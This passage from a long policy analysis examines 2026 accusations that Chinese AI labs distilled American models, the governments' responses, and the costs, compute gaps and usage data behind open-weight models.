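The advisory also contains some odd details. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, both after that period. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 after their release, which might explain some of the entries, but the agencies do not mention the updates. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use.

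The agencies claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and Fable was offline for much of that time, so Fable's answers could have helped with the last stages of post-training but almost certainly not with pre-training. Anthropic's September report is also hard to reconcile with the claim. It names only the less capable Opus in its account of Moonshot's campaign, and it describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked or left out.

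On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of involvement in a campaign to distill its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts, starting in the first week of July, to extract "protected reasoning", the working that its models do not show to users. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

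That is less than a thousandth of the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, though a small number of good examples can be enough to matter. The campaign began at most two weeks before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, so it cannot explain much of that model's ability. It could have contributed more to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October.

Earlier complaints were vaguer. In February, OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of distillation. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, which it blamed on companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

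### China's answers

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed covered them. Alibaba did not answer a June request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime. He accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" now that it is ahead. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies three months after the article.

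The Chinese government replied on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson also said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards.

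Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate method, but they object to the fraudulent accounts and the lack of permission. Much of the ministry's reply, as Xinhua reports it, misses this complaint, and none of it addresses the accounts. Its point about American companies is true, but the best-known example had permission. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used data from the open-weight Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its Inkling model.

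### How much distillation explains

Nathan Lambert took nearly the opposite view from the agencies. Soon after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, he wrote in Interconnects that distillation from closed American models had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Moonshot had described changes to the model's architecture and training that made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. Lambert had also met some of the team in China and thought they were solving many of the same problems as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Other researchers made a similar argument in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, citing the lack of evidence for distillation and the model's technical innovations.

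Lambert is right that copying answers does not produce a new architecture. But the 2.5-fold gain is Moonshot's own figure, and it includes improvements to the training data, which is where any outputs from another model would be used. Lambert also wrote in July, before Anthropic published the larger counts. One would expect good engineers to produce a strong model whether or not they trained it on another strong model's outputs.

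*To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, takes a position in between. It credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers and strong pre-trained models, and argues that distillation helps them most with the expensive last stage of development, from a strong base model to one near the frontier. Distillation could therefore account for a small share of a model's total ability but much of its lead over American open models. This position fits the experiments best, because student models in them gained most when they were already capable. It also suits Sequoia's interests as an investor in start-ups, which would benefit from the cheaper access to teacher models that the firm proposes.

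The public evidence supports both sides in part. In Lambert's July ranking of AI companies by their best model, Moonshot came third, Zhipu fifth and Alibaba eighth. Alibaba should have been well ahead of the other Chinese developers if exchanges with Claude mattered most. The comparison is rough because some of Alibaba's data may have gone into later models.

Anthropic warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Mythos is not available to the public, and Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil it. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to another leading American company's best model to learn from instead. Zhipu therefore seems to have come close to Mythos without learning from it directly.

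General benchmarks can't separate the effects of distillation from those of home-grown research, as SCSP concedes. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's capability index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by that November. Neither distillation nor home-grown research would predict this pattern on its own.

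The accused companies could provide better evidence. Their training records would show how many tokens came from each closed model, and at what stage of training. A company could also repeat its post-training from the same base model, using outputs from an open teacher instead of the closed ones. If the second version scored nearly as high, Lambert would be right that the closed teachers mattered little. If it scored half a year or more behind the first, the agencies would have a much better case. An outside group with enough compute could run a smaller version of this test on an open base model.

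Anthropic could help test how much these companies rely on distillation by publishing the dates on which it cut each of them off. If distillation is the core of their strategy, the models they train afterwards should fall further behind than those of developers that kept their access. Early evidence suggests otherwise, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier when its weights were released in November than Kimi K3 had been in July, even though Anthropic strengthened its detection when it launched Fable 5 in June. This evidence is weak because Moonshot could have gathered much of its data before losing access, or might never have lost it completely.

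### Contracts, licences and the threat of a ban

American law gives the leading companies few ways to stop competitors from training on their outputs. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* explains that companies usually object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service, because it is unsettled whether copyright applies to model weights. LawAI found that a trade-secret claim is unlikely to succeed. Claiming ownership can also be awkward for the companies, as when Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with its own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

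The terms for GPT and Claude bar customers from using the outputs to train competing models. These terms are contractual and bind only those who accept them, so they are of limited use against a company abroad that hides its identity. They have more effect on American developers, who can expect to be sued. For open-weight models, the licence determines whether developers may train on the outputs. DeepSeek's MIT licence permits it, and Sequoia treats Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 as lawful, but other open-weight licences forbid it.

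As a result, an American start-up can lawfully train its model on the outputs of a Chinese model that may have been trained on Claude's outputs, but it cannot lawfully train on Claude's outputs directly.

The US government had considered stronger measures since 2025. Lambert quotes Axios as reporting that the Commerce Department discussed barring unlicensed American business with several Chinese AI developers, and that the White House considered making companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. In an April 2026 memo covered by ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale distillation.

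The dispute escalated after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, Kratsios said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Fable. RedMonk reports that the two officials also raised the idea of banning American companies from using Chinese models. A trade association of small start-ups objected within two days, and the open letter on open weights followed two days later.

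Fedasiuk argued for a narrower response that would sanction companies for large-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. Any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, so a ban on distillation would be unenforceable. Fedasiuk also expected that stopping the campaigns would only slow Chinese developers.

The July threats led to the September advisory rather than a ban. The advisory asks American AI companies to detect distillation, share what they learn and alter their responses to suspected distillers. It does not restrict people who use Chinese models. On 9 September, China's commerce ministry still described sanctions as a threat and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States imposed them. It also mentioned that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI. OpenAI's accusation three weeks later kept the pressure on Moonshot.

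A ban would have done more to increase concentration than to prevent copying. Nobody can recall weights already downloaded, but American hosting companies would have had to stop offering the models. OpenAI and Anthropic would then no longer have faced the substitutes that do most to limit their prices.

### The power to withhold outputs

If distillation is the core of the Chinese developers' strategy, as the agencies claim, then open models are close to the frontier largely because the leading companies sell access to their best models. Those companies can therefore influence who catches up by changing how they sell that access. If Lambert is right, they have much less control.

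Companies have already started to hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it responds, which makes the text less useful for training. In the *DistillGuard* tests, this clearly hindered distillation on only one of three benchmarks, and other changes to the output had little effect. These results suggest that the agencies' advice to change answers subtly may not achieve much. The advice could also harm ordinary customers, because a company that wrongly suspected them of distillation would give them worse answers without telling them. Anthropic did something similar with Fable before critics made it back down.

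Leading AI companies can also restrict who uses their models. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity. But according to Anthropic, when Zhipu found Fable too well protected, it went to a competitor. To work well, these restrictions would have to be similar at every company selling a model near the frontier. Sharing intelligence, as the agencies urge, would make that easier to arrange. But a few companies would then jointly decide who may learn from the best models, a kind of control that supporters of open weights wanted to weaken.

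Withholding a model from the general public, as Anthropic has done with Mythos, is a more reliable way to prevent distillation, but the company gives up most of the sales it could have made. A leading developer might accept that loss for a few months, or for longer if the model was worth more to its own research than to customers. RedMonk attributes American developers' growing reluctance to publish weights partly to fear of distillation.

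Sequoia proposes making access lawful by having the leading companies sell training rights to approved American and allied developers, with audits, limits on sensitive skills and possibly a delay behind the newest models. Open developers in those countries would no longer need a Chinese intermediary, which matters because, as Sequoia notes, Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to China's best models. But the leading companies would set the price and the delay, so they could keep their licensees as far behind as they liked. Sequoia suggests that if the companies did not offer access voluntarily, the government could make it a condition of large federal AI contracts, which would remove some of their control.

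An open developer can escape this dependence only by producing its own teachers, which takes a great deal of compute.

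## What it costs to train and run open-weight models

A common objection to open weights is that free models are of little use to people who can't afford the chips to run them. This objection holds for anyone who wants to run the largest models on their own premises, but it is much weaker for customers who rent a shared copy or can manage with a model small enough for one graphics card. It is strongest for training, because publishing one model's weights does not pay for training the next model.

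### How much memory a model needs

A computer can generate text at a useful speed only if it holds all of the model's weights in fast memory. The space they take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). Accelerators, the chips that data centres use for AI, often have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so K3 would need 20 of them. Fewer would be needed with newer accelerators, which have more memory, but that memory still costs money. A model with 31 billion parameters takes up only 15.5 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on one RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which has 32 gigabytes.

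The computer also needs working memory for intermediate results. This memory normally grows with every token of the conversation, and with long documents or many users it can be about as large as the weights. Moonshot reduced this memory use in K3. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, three quarters of the layers that relate each token to earlier ones keep a fixed-size record instead of a growing one. In an earlier experimental model, the same technique cut memory use by up to 75%.

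### Quantization and mixture-of-experts models

Quantization means storing weights at lower precision, such as four bits each instead of the 16 at which many developers publish them. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantization software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If the weights in a block range from −0.8 to 0.7, the 16 values can be 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. Many of these rounding errors cancel out, but the model usually loses some accuracy.

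| Model | Parameters | File size | Bits per parameter | 80 GB accelerators needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,510 GB | 16 | 19 |
| Hy3 (Tencent) | 295 billion | 598 GB | 16 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 304 billion | 167 GB | 4.4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 55.6 GB | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, quantized | 27 billion | 16.8 GB | 5 | 1, or one gaming card |

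The file sizes come from Willison. K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, but its file is about the same size.

Much of a mixture-of-experts model consists of small sub-networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, so only about 50 billion of its parameters, or less than 2%, are active at a time. This reduces the calculation, but all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. A dense model such as Qwen3.6-27B uses every parameter for every token. K3 therefore does only about twice as much calculation per token as the quantized Qwen model but needs about 90 times as much memory.

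Quantization mainly reduces how much memory a model needs, while a mixture of experts mainly reduces how much computation it needs. People with one graphics card usually run short of memory first, so quantization helps them more.

### How much capability fits on one machine

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model released that July scored 53 on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index then in use, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

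Mozilla measured the loss by type of hardware in September 2026. The best model that runs on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the same index, and the best that runs on a single GPU (the usual kind of AI chip) scored 23 points below.

The second figure already looks out of date. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released in mid-August, scored 52, about eight points below Claude Fable 5's score in July and one point below GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarised, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model of GLM-5.2's class would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months. He called that estimate conservative, and by this index it took about two months.

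Such a model is less impressive in home use than its score suggests, mainly because it is slow. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) tried a 17-gigabyte version on a high-end laptop and on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells for AI. The model produced 15 to 30 tokens per second, compared with 74 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 184 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, both running in data centres. On its default setting, it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle and spent 22,276 of its 25,499 tokens on reasoning. With reasoning turned off, it took just over two minutes, but the picture was worse, and a small program it wrote in that mode had misplaced labels.

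Small models therefore seem to owe part of their ability to long reasoning, which is slowest on the machines they are meant for. Pedal Assist Coding found that Qwen 3.8 took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet on some programming work. Better software can help. Willison got about a 72% speed-up from a feature that guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. Willison also thought that the model would have competed with the best closed models a year earlier, and that nobody needs half a million dollars' worth of data-centre hardware to run a competent model any more. The comparison with closed models is only an impression, but it fits Epoch's estimate from 2025.

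### Hardware prices in 2026

Models that fit on a gaming card improved, but the cards became more expensive. An RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 when Epoch did its study. A year later, Khullar (2026), in *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump*, reported prices above $5,100 in South Korea and pointed to the rising cost of memory and chip manufacturing. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries, found that graphics card prices rose 35% in the three months to November. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, blamed a shortage of memory chips and saw little hope of improvement.

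Data centres compete for memory too. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. But by May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by only about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The periods differ, but people who buy their own cards seem to have fared worse than people who rent.

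### Why shared hosting is cheaper per token

To produce one token, a dense model's computer has to read every weight from memory. With a 17-gigabyte file and 15 to 30 tokens per second, Willison's machines were moving 255 to 510 gigabytes per second, and their processors spent much of the time waiting. If 30 people send requests at once, the computer can read each weight once and use it for all 30. This is called batching, and it explains much of the difference in cost:

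cost per token = hourly cost of the machine ÷ (tokens per hour for each request × requests at once × share of time in use)

A $5,000 card that lasts three years costs 19 cents an hour, before electricity and the rest of the computer. Suppose it produces 100 tokens per second for one user, or 40 per second for each of 30 users.

| Use of the card | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| One user, two hours a day | $6.34 |
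| One user, day and night | $0.53 |
| 30 users at once, day and night | $0.04 |

The cost falls by a factor of more than 140 across the rows, even though the card is the same. In July, DeepSeek sold access to V4 Flash, which scored 50 on the index, for $0.27 per million output tokens. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. Even if the price of Flash rose by a factor of 4.6, to $1.24, access would cost about a fifth as much as owning a card and using it for two hours a day.

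An office can get part of this saving by sharing one machine. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests gaming graphics cards as servers for small businesses, including when many requests arrive at once.

Very large mixture-of-experts models favour hosts with many customers even more. Each token uses 16 of K3's 896 experts, or one in 56. If the choice of experts were random, a host handling 56 requests at once would have to read about 569 experts to produce 56 tokens. That is roughly ten per token instead of 16, so batching would save only about a third of the reading. With 1,000 requests, the host would read fewer than one expert per token. A company with a handful of users has too few simultaneous requests to come close to that, even if it owns the right chips.

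Hosts do not necessarily pass on the savings. When Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. In theory, competition should push prices down towards the cost of running the model, and one day's prices can't rule that out. But K3's licence could limit competition, since large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

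Companies that run models on a large scale can do better. According to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*, the payments company Stripe cut its inference costs by 73% after it moved to open models and vLLM, a program that handles batching. It now makes 50 million calls a day on a third of the GPUs it needed before. Since Stripe was already using GPUs, some of the saving probably came from better software rather than the switch to open models.

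### What local use still offers

People who run a model on their own hardware pay more per token, but they get privacy, a version that never changes and a service that nobody can cut off. Some work can only be done locally. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal. A small model for one task is enough for them, and the cost per token hardly matters.

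Most organisations can get some of these benefits without buying chips. A company can rent a whole server, load the weights onto it and keep the same version for years, though it has to trust the cloud provider with its data. A company that buys tokens from a shared host gives up more privacy, because its requests pass through the host's software.

### The cost of a finished task

A low price per token does not guarantee a low cost per task, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's largest open model, has low token prices, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that it used so many tokens that each task on the Artificial Analysis index cost $1.13. That was less than the $2.03 for Claude Opus 4.8, but more than twice the $0.54 for Qwen3.8-Max's predecessor.

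Failures add to the cost as well. If someone has to redo the work whenever the model fails, then

cost per task = price of the attempt + chance of failure × cost of a failure

The table applies this to index results from July 2026. It treats the score as the percentage of tasks the model gets right, which is only roughly true.

| Model | Score | Price of an attempt | Total if a failure costs $20 | Total if a failure costs $200 |
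|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 50 | $0.03 | $10.03 | $100.03 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 51 | $0.47 | $10.27 | $98.47 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 57 | $0.95 | $9.55 | $86.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 59 | $1.04 | $9.24 | $83.04 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 60 | $2.75 | $10.75 | $82.75 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash is the cheapest choice when a failure costs less than about $11, GPT-5.6 Sol when it costs between about $11 and $170, and Fable 5 when it costs more. K3 is never the cheapest of the five. The differences between K3 and Sol are small enough to be noise, but the table gives little reason to choose K3 on price alone. A stronger reason to choose it is that customers can control it.

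Moonshot's next model followed the same pattern. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. So the best open models don't always undercut closed ones, though smaller open models can be extremely cheap for work where mistakes are easy to fix. These figures will date quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

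### The tenfold gap in training

Developers of open models have far less to spend than their closed competitors. The table shows Epoch AI's figures for 2025. MiniMax's reported figures cover nine months and Zhipu's cover six, so both are scaled up to a full year.

| | Anthropic | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion | $189 million | $366 million |
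| Compute for inference | $2.7 billion | $51 million | $18 million |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $71 million | $54 million |

Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Its figures come from press reports and are less certain than those of the other two, which had to publish their accounts when they listed on the stock market.

The final training run is only a small part of this spending. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the final run's share of research and training compute at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Zhipu. The rest goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on final runs.

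In principle, a company that already knew which ideas worked could skip most of the experiments and match a competitor for a tenth of the money. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Zhipu's does not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain. Epoch considers the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

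Anson Ho of Epoch AI considered two ways besides distillation to overcome the gap. One is to invent better methods. A shortage of chips encourages companies to take risks on efficient designs, but testing new ideas also takes compute. The leaders also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. The other way is to copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy as well, especially from competitors that publish their work. Moonshot had published two of K3's main innovations with code, so OpenAI and Anthropic could use them.

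Ho concluded that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. Such developers have still done better than their compute alone would suggest. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had 20 months earlier, but the best open models are two to ten months behind. Better methods that everyone knows about must explain part of the difference, because they let today's developers get more out of the same chips. Distillation probably explains some of the rest.

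Open developers may find it harder to keep up if the gap widens. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold each year. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. American export controls also make it hard for them to get chips. Epoch's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, but Ho thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

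### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, and three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself. The other four depend mainly on Nvidia chips.

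OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the end of 2025, they and the AI divisions of Google, Meta and SpaceX were using the equivalent of about 6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. The remaining compute, more than half of the total, went to other work, including running open models.

That share may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that if they started at 20% and their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's total, they would use about 80% within five years. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the two companies would have to be able to pay for that much compute. But Epoch already considers them the most likely cause of this year's higher compute rental prices, which every host of an open model also has to pay.

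### Whether open weights move the concentration elsewhere

Much of the income that open weights could divert from model developers to chip makers and cloud companies already goes to those companies. Anthropic spent 60 cents of every dollar it earned in 2025 on running its models for customers. If hosts sold an equally good open model at cost, and it was as expensive to run, customers would pay 60 cents instead of a dollar. All of that would go towards compute, but the owners of the chips would earn no more than before unless lower prices led people to use AI more.

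Nvidia and the cloud companies could also lose money from open models. Anthropic spent another $4.1 billion on compute for research and training that year, which brought its total compute spending to 50% more than its revenue. If open models took away the income that funds such spending, or the investors who cover the shortfall, these suppliers would lose some of their best customers. Nvidia's support for open weights suggests that it expects to gain more from the growth in use than it would lose.

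Open weights would probably take income from OpenAI and Anthropic but leave the chip and cloud business about as concentrated as it is now. Google is the best protected of the large companies, because it earns money from compute whether customers choose its closed models or another developer's open ones.

Open weights do more to spread control, because customers can take them to another provider, but this depends on other providers having spare capacity. If OpenAI and Anthropic came to use most of the world's compute, a customer who wanted to run K3 elsewhere would have to outbid them for chips.

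## Who releases open-weight models and who uses them

Open-weight models handle a large share of the AI traffic that outsiders can see, and most of the popular ones come from a few Chinese developers. The leading American companies still take in far more money. Nobody has a full record of who uses which model, because the leading companies publish little about their traffic and anyone can run downloaded weights without telling the developer. The best available evidence is a download log, data from one marketplace, a survey and a congressional investigation. These sources disagree, partly because they count different things.

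### One market, several scores

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Suppose three closed companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of all use:

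50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800

An open model then takes 30% of all use, drawing customers from the three companies in proportion to their size. They keep 35%, 21% and 14%. With the open model's developer as a fourth company, the score is

35² + 21² + 14² + 30² = 2,762

If ten hosting companies serve the open model equally, each has 3% of all use. Counting hosts instead of developers gives

35² + 21² + 14² + (10 × 3²) = 1,952

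Spending may change much less than use. If the open model costs a fifth as much as the closed ones, it has 30% of use but about 8% of spending, and the score for spending by developer is about 3,290. The score by host can also understate concentration. If all ten hosts rent their chips from the same cloud company, and the closed companies each have their own, the score by chip owner goes back up to 2,762.

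The number of independent hosts is a useful measure for customers worried about losing service, while spending is more useful for judging who can afford to train the next model.

### Downloads from Hugging Face

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. For most comparisons they also left out downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. For example, the serving program vLLM downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers run their tests.

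Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, while the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Individuals and international online groups accounted for most of the rest.

The shares of the ten largest developers in that year imply an HHI of roughly 460 to 570, which would make this a very fragmented market. It would look more concentrated if converted copies counted towards the original developer's share. The largest developer, with 16.4%, was the LM Studio community, which mainly converts other developers' models into formats that suit home computers. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen 4.6%. The data also include image generators and text classifiers, which do not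 compete with Claude or GPT.

Downloads are a poor guide to use, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a hobbyist can download ten models and never open them. The study also ended before most of the models that now matter were released. A congressional report put the Chinese share of downloads at 41% for the year before November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Some of the difference from 17.1% may come from the counting method, though Chinese models have clearly become more popular. Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China.

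Longpre and colleagues also found that the share of downloads going to models whose training data is available fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Outsiders have some chance of rebuilding these models.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's data are more recent and measure actual use, but they cover only requests made through its marketplace. It handled 235 trillion tokens in the week to 6 December 2026, according to the Yicai article *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (刘, 2026). Seven of the top ten models were Chinese and processed 57.6% of all tokens, while the three American ones processed 9%. Yet American companies received slightly more requests than Chinese ones.

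Requests vary in length, from a one-line question to an agent's next step with much of a software project attached. The December figures imply that requests to DeepSeek averaged about 40,000 tokens, and requests to other developers about 24,000. DeepSeek's token count therefore overstates how often people choose it, though it also received the most requests of any developer, at 30.6%, compared with 21.4% for OpenAI and 17.6% for Google.

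Writing code accounts for 16.2% of all spending on OpenRouter, the largest share of any task. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of coding spending in November, and Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1%. DeepSeek's most popular model received 5.2%, although it processed almost a third of all tokens on the platform.

| Measure | Period | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|---|
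| Hugging Face downloads of new models | Year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| OpenRouter tokens, models in the top ten | Week to 6 December 2026 | 57.6% | 9% |
| OpenRouter requests, four developers from each country | Week to 6 December 2026 | 43.9% | 46.9% |
| OpenRouter spending on writing code, top model from each country | November 2026 | 10.1% | 22% |

Opus 5.5 costs about twice as much per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the two models probably processed similar amounts of code. Customers can switch between them on OpenRouter with almost no effort, yet they paid the higher price for Opus 5.5 on about half of that work. Economic theory predicts this kind of premium for valuable tasks.

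The American and Chinese shares do not correspond exactly to closed and open models. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) lists Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra among the three American models in the top nine in late November. Some of the traffic also brought in no revenue, since the top ten on OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* in early September included free versions of Nemotron and of a MiniMax model.

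Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives a total of 7.18 trillion tokens for a week in November 2025, when only one Chinese model was in the top nine. A year later, a single DeepSeek model processed nine times as many tokens in a week.

OpenRouter's data still cover only a small part of the market. The company warns that its rankings exclude purchases made directly from a model's developer. Longpre and colleagues decided not to use the data because they cover a limited selection of users and models, and because OpenRouter attracts traffic for models that are hard to get elsewhere. Its users are probably more willing to try different models than someone who only wants Claude and can go directly to Anthropic. The data also miss a good deal of open-model use. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing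 more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or over 280 trillion a week, which is more than OpenRouter's total in December.

### Mozilla's survey of developers

Surveys can capture use that leaves no public trace. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, run with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Those three groups add up to 100%, so the percentages apply only to developers who use AI models.

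Half of these developers use open models alongside closed ones rather than instead of them. Open models may still hold down prices, because a developer who has both set up can easily move work between them. But the survey counts people, so someone who runs a small model at weekends is weighted the same as someone who sends Claude a million requests a day.

Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, meaning use in a working product or service. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools rather than the models themselves. Only 17% of respondents complained that open models performed too poorly, while 24% mentioned maintenance and 23% mentioned the difficulty of deployment. But the most common complaint, from 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or compute, which better tools can reduce only so far. Mozilla responds that people who gave up on open models were no more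 likely to complain about cost than those who kept using them. That is reasonable evidence about why people leave, but weaker evidence about why others never got a project into production.

### American companies that use Chinese models

A report by two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, gives some examples of what companies do with open models, which surveys and traffic data do not show. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published it with the House Select Committee on China on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation in which the committees obtained documents and briefings from three companies.

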